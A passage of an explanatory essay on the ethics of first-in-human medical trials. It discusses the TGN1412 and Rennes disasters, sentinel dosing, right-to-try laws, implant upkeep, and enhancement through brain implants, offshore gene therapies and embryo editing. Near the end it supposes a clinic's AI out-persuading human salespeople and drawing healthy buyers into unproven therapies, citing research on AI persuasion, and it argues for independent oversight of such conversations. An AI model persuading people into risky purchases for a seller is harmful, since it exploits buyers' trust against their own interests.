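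Surgeons also can't operate on a competent adult who refuses, since that would be assault. Spillman and Sade accept this, writing that the decision about removal ordinarily stays with participants and that doctors should be free to tell them they can refuse even after agreeing in advance. If so, the contract isn't really binding, but it would still be useful as a written plan for how the trial will end.

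A binding promise is easier to defend when breaking it would endanger other people. Lifelong blood tests are a small burden compared with the spread of a new virus, though regulators should shorten the monitoring if no infections appear. Saving a sponsor money is a poor reason to hold someone to an operation they no longer want. Spillman and Sade's other suggestion, an escrow account for the device's upkeep, is a better way to handle the expense.

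### Should review boards cap the risk?

If a competent adult fully understands a dangerous trial and wants to join, it isn't obvious why a committee should be able to stop them. Adults are allowed to climb dangerous mountains, and Ronald Herrick was allowed to give his twin a kidney. In *Limits to research risks* (2009), the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe argued against fixing any upper limit on risk in advance. But they also pointed out that the benefit to society from a particular study is uncertain, which is a reason for caution before exposing anyone to a substantial chance of serious harm.

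Another bioethicist, David Resnik, argued in 2012 that healthy volunteers should not face more than a 1% chance of serious harm. The research on misconception and optimism supports some limit, because the consent that is supposed to justify the risk is often defective. A limit also makes sense because a review board can see animal results that participants would struggle to interpret, and because a single death can stop a field of research for years.

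A numerical cap on risk is hard to apply to the first use of a treatment. If the true chance of serious harm were 26%, there would be about a 5% chance that the first ten people all avoided serious harm. About 300 people would have to receive the treatment without serious harm before researchers could be reasonably confident that the risk was below 1%, and by then the treatment would no longer be new.

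Miller and Joffe seem right that no single ceiling suits everyone. A 30% risk of death could be acceptable to someone with a month to live and absurd for a healthy volunteer. A board can compare the worst plausible outcome with what would probably happen to the person otherwise, and refuse if the worst outcome would deprive them of decades of good life for little or no expected benefit. This approach would have stopped the Pennsylvania team from enrolling people like Gelsinger only if the board had considered death plausible. The researchers thought they could manage the toxicity. Such judgements can therefore be wrong too, but they don't depend on an unknown probability.

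### Right-to-try laws

Right-to-try laws let seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs outside trials without the FDA's permission. The federal law, passed in 2018, covers people with life-threatening conditions who have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial. The drug must have completed phase 1 and still be in active development, so the law doesn't apply to a drug's first use in people.

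Supporters of these laws argue that patients should make the decision because they bear the consequences. Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this case for people with Huntington's disease in Reason's *Huntington's patients shouldn't need the FDA's permission to take risks* (2026). Huntington's destroys brain cells over many years, and no approved drug slows it. The company uniQure reported that after three years, the disease had progressed about 75% more slowly in patients given the higher dose of its gene therapy, AMT-130, than in similar untreated patients from a database. Someone losing abilities every year has good reason to want it now. But the study had no randomised control group, and the treatment is irreversible because it injects a virus deep into the brain through holes in the skull.

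Few patients seem to have used the federal law. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for 2018 to 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024, and some drugs may appear in more than one period. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients. President Trump has said the law saved thousands of lives, but *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House gave no evidence when fact-checkers asked for it. Singer, who supported the law, now says it has failed.

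One reason is that the FDA was rarely the obstacle. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, it approved 17,806 of 17,964 expanded access requests for individual patients, or 99%. Companies refuse far more often, and neither expanded access nor right to try obliges them to supply a drug. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use right to try. People on both sides of the right-to-try debate think the campaign at least made more patients aware of expanded access.

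Bypassing the FDA through right-to-try also makes the patient's consent less informed. The agency can see confidential results from other trials and require changes to a treatment plan before it approves a request. A patient and doctor acting alone may not know that the same drug has just hurt someone else. Later patients are worse off too, because the law limits how the FDA can use the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains this limit. The FDA's summary lists no case in which the agency used right-to-try outcomes in reviewing a drug.

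Politicians are nevertheless extending the right to try. The White House's April 2026 executive order, *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness*, directs agencies to create a right-to-try route for psychedelic drugs. A bill introduced in June would cover treatments made for individual patients with life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases (Rossmann, 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*).

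Montana has gone furthest in widening access to experimental treatments. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) created licences for experimental treatment centres, which must spend 2% of their profits on access to care for residents. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, anyone who consents and can pay is in principle eligible, including healthy people, and the first clinic may open around the end of 2026.

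Montana requires some protections that the federal law lacks. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each centre to have a review board with at least five members who have no financial interest in it. The centre must report serious adverse events to the state within five days, and the board must publish a yearly summary of outcomes. Patients must receive a written account of the costs and the full text of the state's rules on immunity from lawsuits. People considering an implant must also be told about the risks of removal and the need for long-term monitoring. If centres follow these rules, Montana's patients may learn more from one another's outcomes than federal right-to-try patients do. But they will still pay for drugs that may have completed only phase 1, and most drugs that fail do so after that phase.

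### A model disclosure

The table uses an invented brain implant and invented figures to show what a doctor could tell a first recipient with a stable spinal injury. The doctor should then ask the person to explain, in their own words, what they expect to happen to them, because people can understand a study in general and still misunderstand their own part in it.

| Subject | What the doctor tells the recipient |
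|---|---|
| Purpose | We want to learn whether this implant works in people. We did not design the study around your care, and you may get nothing from it. |
| What is known | Surgeons have put similar electrodes into 40 people, and six needed another operation. Nobody has ever had this implant. |
| What only animals have shown | We tested it in 14 sheep and 6 monkeys. It worked for up to 11 months. One sheep died of bleeding in the brain. |
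| What nobody knows | We don't know how likely you are to have a bleed, how long the implant will work, or whether we could remove it safely after several years. Something we haven't thought of could disable or kill you. If anyone gives you a percentage, they are guessing. |
| Who profits | The company owns the design and the data. Your surgeon has shares in it worth about $200,000. You will not receive any of the profits. |
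| What later patients will get | They will know what happened to you. If the electrodes move, we will change the design for them, but scarring may prevent you from having the new version. You could wait two years and perhaps get a better implant. |
| Leaving the study | You can stop the research sessions at any time without losing your ordinary medical care. We will not remove the implant unless you agree at that time. |
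| If the company fails | An independent trustee holds $400,000 for you. We expect it to cover ten years of repairs, or removal if you want it. After that, nobody has promised to pay. |

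## How should first use be staged so that early harm protects the next person?

Harm to the first person protects the second only if doctors notice it before they treat the second. In a London drug trial in March 2006, doctors had almost no chance to do so because six healthy men received the antibody TGN1412 within an hour. All six needed intensive care within 16 hours.

### Six men in one hour

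The German company TeGenero had designed TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody activates immune cells called T cells by attaching to CD28, a protein on their surface. In rodents it mainly multiplied the T cells that calm immune reactions. But most T cells carry CD28, and the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the disaster may have begun with the failure to find out why the drug seemed so selective.

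The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 500 times less than the 50 milligrams that monkeys had tolerated. The margin didn't protect them, because human T cells reacted far more strongly than monkey ones. According to a review titled *TGN1412*, the monkeys had shown hints of this reaction by releasing small amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that later made the volunteers ill, and the company had done too few tests on human cells. Another company later gave volunteers the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, without setting off the same reaction.

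The research unit gave eight men infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. The first of the six received the drug at 8:00 and the last at 9:00. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. Fever and low blood pressure followed, and then their lungs and kidneys began to fail. All six survived, but the two sickest needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. One man lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to the NZ Herald.

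Stopping the trial at the first headache would have been too late for most of the six men. If the first man's headache began after 50 minutes, the earliest recorded time, the fifth man was already receiving the drug. An hour between doses might not have been enough, because headaches are common in drug trials and the men's blood pressure did not fall until about four hours after infusion. If the second man's dose had been scheduled a full day after the first man's, only the first man would have become critically ill, and the other five would never have received the drug.

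TeGenero had told the ethics committee that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but not zero. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the plan to dose eight men within two hours. The unit also sent its blood samples to an outside laboratory, so the results weren't available while the men were getting worse. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that researchers justify the interval between volunteers and state in advance how long safety test results take to come back.

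### The Rennes trial

A day's gap would not have prevented the next disaster. In January 2016, the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller made by the Portuguese company Bial, on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance made by the body. Some volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others had taken 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without obvious brain damage. The next group took 50 milligrams a day.

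On January 10, the fifth day of dosing, one man developed blurred vision and a severe headache, and by evening he was in hospital. Bird, Bailey and colleagues report in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that Biotrial gave the other five treated volunteers their sixth dose at about eight the next morning, although a second volunteer had also had symptoms. The first man was in a coma by late morning and died on January 17. Four of the other five went to hospital with symptoms by January 12.

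Skipping the sixth dose might not have spared them, because they had already taken five, but postponing it for a day would have had almost no downside.

The French medicines regulator, ANSM, appointed a committee to investigate the cause. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) concludes that the drug had probably built up in the brain and attached to something other than its target. By the fifth day, each volunteer had taken 250 milligrams, more than the earlier group had taken in ten days. A dose of 5 milligrams already blocked almost all of the enzyme, so a dose ten times higher could add side effects but hardly any of the intended effect. When Biotrial raised the dose from 20 to 50 milligrams, the latest blood-level results came from the group on 10 milligrams.

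Biotrial's stopping rules were also too weak. One called for a halt to dose increases if at least four of the six people given the drug in a group had the same severe reaction. If a drug severely harms half the people who take it, it will harm four or more in a group of six only 34% of the time. A rule that required two cases would halt dose increases 89% of the time.

The French committee found that the trial had followed the applicable rules, and it criticised "the supremacy of rules over common sense".

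### The European rules

European regulators wrote their first guideline on first-in-human trials after the London disaster and revised it after Rennes, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers the starting dose, the order of dosing, dose increases, stopping rules and oversight.

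Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which researchers expect the drug to become active. To choose the starting dose, researchers find the highest dose that did no harm in animals and convert it to a human equivalent. They also use human cells, where possible, to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect. They then usually reduce the starting dose further by a safety factor based on how new the drug is, whether its effects are reversible and how well the animals represent people.

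Sentinel dosing means treating one person and watching for harm before treating the next. In a placebo-controlled trial, a second person can receive the placebo at the same time. Biotrial used sentinel dosing only in its lowest-dose group, but the guideline recommends it for every group. How long researchers wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how much they know about it.

Suppose a drug quickly injures half of the people who take it, and a trial plans to give it to six. Treating all six at once would injure three on average. Treating one person first, called a sentinel, and then the other five together if the sentinel stays well would injure 1.75 on average. Treating them one at a time and stopping at the first injury would injure about one. But a single sentinel has a 90% chance of missing a harm that affects one person in ten, and will also miss a harm that appears after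 the wait. A sentinel could have protected the Rennes volunteers only by taking the same daily dose at least several days ahead of them.

Researchers must also set the largest permitted dose increase and a maximum exposure before the trial begins. They review the previous group's results before each increase, and should take smaller steps where a slightly higher dose could do much more harm. In *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of DNDI‐6148, a novel agent for leishmaniasis*, for example, researchers doubled the dose four times, from 10 to 160 milligrams, then limited the last three increases to between 27% and 38% each. The final increase in the Rennes trial was 150%.

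In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe reactions. Patients may reasonably accept more risk. Under the plan for a liver disease trial, *Investigating the safety and activity of the use of BTT1023 (Timolumab)*, dosing could continue if one of six patients had a dose-limiting reaction but would stop if two did.

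The guideline is weakest on independent monitoring, because it asks companies only to consider including outside experts on the safety committee. In Rennes, a committee from Bial and Biotrial decided that visual disturbances in two volunteers on 10 milligrams were unrelated to the drug. Its members may have been right, but they worked for the companies that wanted the trial to continue. At least one person with the power to stop dosing should have no stake in the result.

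### Who should take the first dose?

After the London trial, a government-appointed group led by the scientist Gordon Duff suggested that some risky trials could use patients instead of healthy volunteers, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The Royal Statistical Society went further, proposing to exclude healthy volunteers from any trial that assessors rate as high risk. Patients might benefit from the drug, but they may also be less able to survive a bad reaction. The men in London were young and fit, which probably helped them survive. A frail patient might have died, and doctors might have blamed the disease rather than the drug.

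The sickest patients have the least to lose, so surgeons offered them the first pig hearts. Researchers may also learn the least from them, because they can die even if the treatment works. They may also be too ill to weigh the offer properly. Stable adults have time to think, can report subtle side effects, and live long enough for late harms to appear. But they can lose decades of life, as Jesse Gelsinger did.

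A good first participant is often someone between these extremes, who is getting worse despite existing treatment but is well enough to understand the risks, survive a complication and show whether the treatment works. Tim Andrews, who had poor odds of getting a human kidney in time, came close to this. Stable adults are a better choice for devices that surgeons can remove safely. Some diseases kill in infancy, leaving no adult patients to ask, so doctors have to start with children, preferably those with the worst outlook whose organs can still recover.

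In his 1969 essay *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the people who best understand a study's aim and share it should volunteer first, starting with the researchers themselves. He thought researchers should turn last to people who are poor, dependent or badly informed, even though they are often the easiest to recruit. In his view, an experiment treats its subject as a mere thing, and only a person who makes its aim their own is spared this indignity.

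Philip Kennedy, the neurologist who helped give Johnny Ray his brain implant, came close to following Jonas's advice. In 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own brain. Unlike his paralysed patients, he could speak, so he could compare the signals from words he said aloud with those from words he only imagined. But he temporarily lost his speech after the operation, and surgeons later had to remove part of the implant because the wound wouldn't close.

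Kennedy understood the risks better than almost anyone, but inventors have reasons to underestimate the dangers of their inventions. Most researchers don't have the disease they study, and junior staff might feel pressure to volunteer. Jonas's order is most useful for choosing among patients with similar medical prospects. A patient who has followed the research for years and wants it to succeed should be treated before one who agreed because a doctor suggested it.

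### Surgery

Surgeons can't start with a small fraction of a heart transplant, the way drug trials can start with a small dose. In 2009, a group of surgeons and research methodologists proposed IDEAL (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study), a set of stages for operations, in *The Lancet*.

In the first stage, surgeons try a new operation on one patient or a few and report every case, including failures. A small number of surgeons then refine it on perhaps a few dozen patients, recording each change and the reason for it. In the exploration stage, more hospitals join, and surgeons agree on what the operation involves and measure how their results improve with practice. A randomised trial follows where possible, and registries then track patients for years.

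If surgeons had followed such a plan in 1968, a few centres, rather than 50 teams, would have done most of the early heart transplants. The surgeons could also have agreed in advance when to pause, instead of drifting into an unofficial moratorium. But IDEAL is voluntary, so a hospital that wants to announce a first can ignore it.

Surgeons can sometimes test a procedure in a brain-dead person before trying it in the first living patient. In 2023, a team in New York kept a pig kidney working for two months in a brain-dead man, with his family's consent. This let doctors study rejection in a human body with no risk of harming him, though they could not learn how a living recipient would feel or recover.

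### Treatments made for one patient

A gene-editing treatment for one child's mutation may never have a second recipient. The FDA can allow doctors to use it, as it did for KJ Muldoon, without approving it for sale. The agency's February 2026 draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, describes how developers might get approval for such treatments.

Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Guidance on "Plausible Mechanism Framework"* (2026) explains that the draft guidance covers severely debilitating or life-threatening conditions with a known genetic cause and focuses on gene editing and RNA-based drugs. A developer must identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and show that the treatment acts on it directly, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026).

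Where a randomised trial isn't feasible, the developer can rely on other evidence. Arnall Golden Gregory's *New Frontier* lists biological measurements, proof that the treatment reached its target, and comparisons with untreated patients. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* points out that the FDA's draft creates no new approval pathway and that the usual legal standards still apply. The draft is also non-binding, and Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026) identifies significant questions it leaves open for companies.

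The comparison with untreated patients is convincing only if the disease takes a predictable course, as the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy does.

A patient can be the first to receive a particular gene edit but not the first to receive its delivery method. Suppose ten children with different mutations each receive a custom editor in the same type of fat droplet. The tenth child's doctors can learn from the other nine whether the droplets damage the liver, but they can learn much less about whether the tenth child's editor will change the wrong gene. Regulators should treat the ten as one sequence, with pauses between children and a shared stopping rule. If the droplets may have killed one child, the other treatments should stop until investigators know more.

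Doctors can also stage a treatment within one patient, as KJ's doctors did by starting with a very low dose. This is much harder with AAV because it provokes antibodies.

### Paying for an implant's upkeep

A person with a working implant may need repairs, software updates and eventually removal long after the trial has ended. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki calls for sponsors and others to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep receiving a treatment that has helped them if they still need it. Such arrangements do little for participants if the sponsor goes bankrupt.

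The escrow account that Spillman and Sade suggested would solve this problem by setting money aside for each participant, but it is expensive. If support costs $35,000 a year and removal costs $50,000, ten years of support followed by removal would cost $400,000 per person, which a small company might be unable to put in escrow.

Insurance would be cheaper, because most companies would pay for upkeep themselves and the insurer would pay only if a company failed. If a third of companies failed, on average halfway through the ten years, the expected cost would be $75,000 per participant. The insurer would need extra reserves, since several companies may fail together when investors lose interest in a field. This insurance would be separate from the injury cover that the Royal Statistical Society recommended for all healthy volunteers in first-in-human trials.

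Users of the Argus II retinal implant found that money is not enough if only the manufacturer can repair the device. Before the first operation, the company should give an independent trustee the designs, software, spare parts and instructions for safe medical scans. If the company fails, another organisation should have the legal right to use them. Regulators should require both this deposit and the insurance before allowing a long-term implant. The insurance should pay for removal, but participants should be free to keep the device.

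### Telling people outside the trial

Stopping one trial does not protect people in other trials of similar treatments. The Royal Statistical Society reports that after the London disaster, the British regulator identified six first-in-human trials of higher-risk drugs that had not begun, and all six sponsors agreed to suspend their plans. News of the disaster was public within a day, but the public did not learn of Mei's death in Shanghai for almost 16 months.

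Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, a company should tell researchers and participants about a serious safety problem before the next planned dose, and quickly tell regulators about serious unexpected reactions. Volunteers in a competitor's trial may hear nothing about these problems. Bird and colleagues report that Bial had still not published its summary of the animal results eleven months after the death in Rennes.

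According to Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*, the Duff group wanted companies to share trial information much more freely, even when a trial failed. A sensible minimum would be a public notice within a week of any death or life-threatening reaction that the treatment may have caused. The notice should give the dose, the method of delivery, the time until symptoms appeared and whether dosing has stopped, but it need not yet explain the reaction.

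Early notices will sometimes cause unnecessary pauses. After the Rennes death, Janssen suspended trials of its own FAAH inhibitor, and the FDA later concluded that similar drugs did not pose the same danger. Such a pause may delay a trial by months, but continuing to give people a dangerous drug could kill someone who would have refused it had they known.

### What caution costs

Waiting between participants also delays treatment for patients outside the trial. Suppose a disease kills 1,200 people a year, and a new drug has a 10% chance of working well enough to prevent half of those deaths. Each day of delay would then lead to an average of 0.16 more deaths. Pausing for one day in each of eight dose groups would lead to about 1.3 more deaths on average.

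Disasters like the one in London are so rare that sentinel dosing may not save many volunteers. But a disaster can also set back a whole field. If one trial in 100 would otherwise end in a disaster that delayed useful treatment by two years, preventing those disasters would save an average of 1.2 future patients per trial, as well as protecting the volunteers. One in 100 is far too high an estimate for ordinary drugs, though it may be realistic for an unfamiliar type of gene therapy. Long pauses are therefore easiest to justify for the newest and least reversible treatments.

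Many pauses add less delay than this, because researchers have to wait for laboratory results anyway. There are also better ways to save time than skipping pauses. The FDA's clarification of manufacturing requirements, for example, should save far more time than eight one-day pauses would take.

When patients are dying, doctors can't wait for every late harm to appear before treating the next person. If doctors in the Paris SCID-X1 trial had treated one boy and then waited the three years that the first leukaemia took to appear, most of the others would have died or undergone a riskier transplant. For patients like these, doctors should wait only long enough to see the harms that appear quickly, and keep checking earlier recipients for slower ones.

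The table applies these principles to a new treatment for a serious disease. The numbers are suggestions. A review board should shorten the waits for patients who would otherwise die and lengthen them if the treatment is irreversible and the patient is stable.

| Gate | Evidence required | Number treated | Waiting period | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Animal results from the first days as well as later months; tests on human cells; independent review; funds for injuries and upkeep | 1 | At least a day for a simple drug, 4 weeks for a gene therapy and 3 months for an implant | Death or serious harm that the treatment may have caused |
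| Rest of the first group | The first person's full results, reviewed by someone with no stake in the trial | 2 to 5, one at a time | The same wait after each person | One serious reaction, or severe reactions in two people |
| Higher doses or healthier patients | Safety results and blood levels from every earlier group | 3 to 6 at each dose, starting with one | Until all planned results arrive, and longer if the drug builds up in the body | The same harms, or blood levels that rise much faster than the dose |
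| Wider trial | A settled dose or technique, and signs of a benefit that patients can notice | 20 to 100 | 6 to 12 months of results from the earlier groups | More serious harm than a limit set in advance |
| Comparison with existing care | Good reason to think the new treatment may be better | Hundreds, or every willing patient if the disease is very rare | Until the planned analyses | Clear evidence that the new treatment is worse |
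| General use | Approval, a public registry and guaranteed support for implants | Anyone likely to benefit | No further wait, but up to 15 years of checks after gene therapy | Late harm that outweighs the benefit; for new implants, loss of guaranteed support |

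## What changes when healthy people are offered enhancement?

A patient can weigh the danger of a new treatment against the harm the disease would do without it. For a healthy person, who has no such harm to avoid, an enhancement is worth its risk only if it makes an already good life longer or better. Healthy people also usually lose little by waiting, since most of them will still be well when better evidence arrives.

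Suppose a healthy 40-year-old can expect to live 40 more years, and a new anti-ageing injection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her soon afterwards. That risk shortens her life by about 15 days on average. If the injection has a 1 in 100 chance of adding three years, she gains only about 11 days on average and should refuse. If the chance is 1 in 10, she gains about 110 days, so the injection looks worthwhile. But if she waits for trial results, she can skip the injection if it fails and may still get most of the three years if it works.

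Ageing blurs the difference between patients and healthy people. A 75-year-old who is losing muscle may have no particular disease, but he will probably get weaker without treatment and has less time to wait. Embryo editing raises a separate problem, because parents choose for a child who will live with the result.

### What healthy people can get in late 2026

No company is known to sell an implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) to healthy people, so there is no price to compare. Neuralink's listed trials are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or vision loss. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, estimate that fewer than 200 people have ever received a permanent BCI for controlling movement or machines. The closest thing to a result from a healthy user is Philip Kennedy's experiment on himself, which left him temporarily unable to speak.

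Noland Arbaugh and Casey Harrell gained a lot from their implants because they had lost abilities that healthy people have. Someone who can already use a mouse and talk would gain far less from the same devices. In *Brain implants are on their way*, bioethicist Jecker and neurosurgeon Ko argue that only a large benefit could justify a permanent implant while its risks remain so uncertain.

Longevity gene therapies are already on sale offshore. Minicircle, a company in Austin, Texas, uses plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. A plasmid enters the cell's nucleus but doesn't become part of the person's own DNA, and the cell uses it to make a protein. The effect usually wears off within weeks or months, according to MIT Technology Review (2017).

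Minicircle's first product makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that increases muscle mass. Fortune (2023) reported that each treatment cost $25,000 on the Honduran island of Roatán. The company didn't charge Bryan Johnson, a wealthy entrepreneur known for trying to reverse his own ageing. One scientist warned that the therapy "will kill someone".

The follistatin trial could not have shown whether that warning was right. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, researchers aimed to recruit 43 people, who had to show "openness to morphological change". They tested participants' blood before the injection and three months later, and participants could report harmful effects through an online form. A higher follistatin level would not show that anyone was stronger or would live longer, and three months is too short to reveal harms that develop slowly.

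Minicircle's next product raises levels of klotho, a protein that declines with age. The British charity Progress Educational Trust reported that the company had opened a waiting list and planned to offer klotho in 2026 in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama. Mice that make extra klotho live up to 30% longer, and klotho injections improved memory in older monkeys. But a child with a rare genetic disorder that gave her too much klotho had weak bones and growth problems.

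About 24 people were due to take part in the first klotho trial, and the company had not published its results. Mac Davis, who runs Minicircle, took the therapy himself. He reported dizzy spells and an altered sense of time, along with fewer food sensitivities and what felt like a stronger immune system. With no comparison group, nobody can tell which of these the klotho caused.

CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* describes a second trial, which gives both genes to 30 healthy people. It also has no comparison group, and Minicircle scheduled it to last just over six months. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Klotho Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*, the company runs its klotho research outside the FDA's jurisdiction, though Davis told Entrepreneur that it plans to apply to the agency.

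Another company, Unlimited Biotechnology, is testing a follistatin therapy that is harder to undo. In a trial listed on ClinicalTrialsFinder as *CALM-AF-AI*, it plans to give 12 people aged 45 to 75 the follistatin gene in an adeno-associated virus (AAV). Some will also receive a plasmid meant to grow blood vessels. A gene delivered by AAV can keep working for years, and receiving AAV now might rule out an AAV treatment for a serious disease later.

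### Editing embryos

Embryo editing isn't on sale. Two companies that hoped to offer it, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, shut down because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of the technology. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only on severe inherited diseases and only in the United States. Another company, Preventive, remains active. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington argues that treating an adult who is already sick usually can't reverse the damage, according to Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*.

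Before starting Preventive, Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Gene therapies for patients often cost millions.

The US Congress effectively bans pregnancies with edited embryos by adding a clause to its spending bills each year that stops the FDA from considering such proposals. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates instead. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state right-to-try laws as a way around the federal ban.

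In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Editing has become more precise since then. In June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that base editing could correct harmful variants of two genes in human embryos with fairly high efficiency, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

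Precise editing tools don't solve the problem of mosaicism, in which an edit changes only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If an edit has gone wrong in a fifth of the cells, and the clinic tests five at random, there is a 33% chance that all five will look fine. The parents would then start a pregnancy believing that the edit had worked, and the child could pass a faulty edit to later generations.

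Few couples need embryo editing to avoid a disease, because most can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that editing could help in fewer than a dozen US births a year, where the parents would otherwise pass a disorder on to every embryo. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that the technology was therefore useful only for enhancement. He thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade". Many genes affect intelligence, the trait that most interested Berry's audience, so changing a few of them might achieve little even if the editing were safe.

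### AI can design treatments faster than doctors can follow people up

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how the company's general-purpose AI models had designed new proteins. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 designs would yield about 110 that bind. This is useful to researchers because they can generate designs cheaply and discard the failures.

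Binding means only that a protein sticks to the molecule it was designed for. Researchers still have to learn whether it has the intended effect in living cells, what else it sticks to, how the immune system reacts, and which doses are toxic. TGN1412 put six men in intensive care by binding to its intended target.

Faster design could expose many people before a slow harm appears. Suppose a company releases a new longevity therapy every three months and sells each version to 50 people. If the first version causes cancer after three years, the company will have sold 12 versions to 600 people by the time anyone sees a case. Groups of 50 are also too small to reveal a fairly uncommon harm.

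AI may also make new treatments safer by predicting which designs are toxic or by spotting side effects in medical records sooner. But if a harm takes five years to appear, researchers can't trust predictions about it until they have checked them against people they have followed for five years.

### Should a seller's AI advise the buyer?

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People probably think harder about a gene therapy than about a donation, so AI's advantage may be smaller when it is selling gene therapy.

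A clinic needs to persuade only a few people, though. In a hypothetical case where human salespeople persuade 1% of 10,000 enquirers and an AI persuades 3%, another 200 healthy people will take an unproven therapy, even though the therapy hasn't improved. This is why good salesmanship matters more when the product is risky and the buyer doesn't need it.

AI could also improve consent. It can explain a plasmid to a buyer in any language, as many times as she likes, and check whether she has understood. But the seller chooses the AI's goals.

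Clinics already mix education with selling. In June 2026, GARM, the Roatán clinic that hosted Minicircle's follistatin trial, held a three-day klotho event at a beach resort, where three klotho scientists spoke to 22 attendees (GARM, 2026). The clinic had a stake in the therapy and chose the speakers and the setting, though the scientists may still have given a balanced account.

A seller's AI shouldn't advise anyone on whether to buy. It could reasonably answer questions about the price, the dose and what happened to earlier users, if an independent reviewer has approved the answers and can read the conversations. Advice should come from someone who earns the same whether or not the buyer goes ahead. A buyer's own AI assistant could help, if its maker takes no commission from clinics. The buyer could ask it for the best case against the treatment, which the seller has no reason to provide.

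### Pressure to keep pace

According to Jecker and Ko, Elon Musk's ultimate goal for BCIs is to help people, including healthy ones, "keep pace" with AI. Vance writes that people in Silicon Valley call the joining of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge".

A healthy person can already use AI by typing or talking, so an implant would help only if it worked better than a keyboard or microphone. Someone who spends two hours a day typing, and could do it twice as fast by thought, would save an hour a day. That would be a large benefit, but most people spend much of their writing time deciding what to say. A faster connection wouldn't speed that up or help them judge whether the AI's answer was right. AI companies can also release a better model within months, whereas replacing electrodes takes another operation.

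Some people want embryo editing for a similar reason. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project and helped organise the conference where Berry spoke, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes a more intelligent generation could prevent this. But a child conceived in 2027 would not reach adulthood until the mid-2040s, which may be too late if the danger is as urgent as he believes.

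Competition can push people into enhancements they don't want. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to edit embryos reluctantly. He gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and is offered a way to change their child's skin colour. The parent might find the idea abhorrent and still feel obliged to accept.

The same could happen at work. Suppose 1,000 lawyers compete for the same promotions, and an implant makes its user 10% faster but seriously injures 1% of users. The first lawyer to get one moves ahead. If they all get one, nobody is ahead and about ten are seriously injured, though clients may still benefit from faster work. A longer life isn't competitive, because one person's extra years are worth just as much if other people have them too. A useful question for anyone considering an enhancement is whether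 they would still want it if everyone else had it.

### Does an early lead last?

An early adopter's advantage lasts only until other people can get something as good, and later versions are often cheaper and better. Suppose a worker who earns $80,000 a year pays $25,000 for an enhancement that raises her earnings by 10%. Two years later, her competitors buy a version that costs $5,000 and raises theirs by 20%. By then she has earned an extra $16,000, less than she paid, and if she can't upgrade, she is now behind her competitors.

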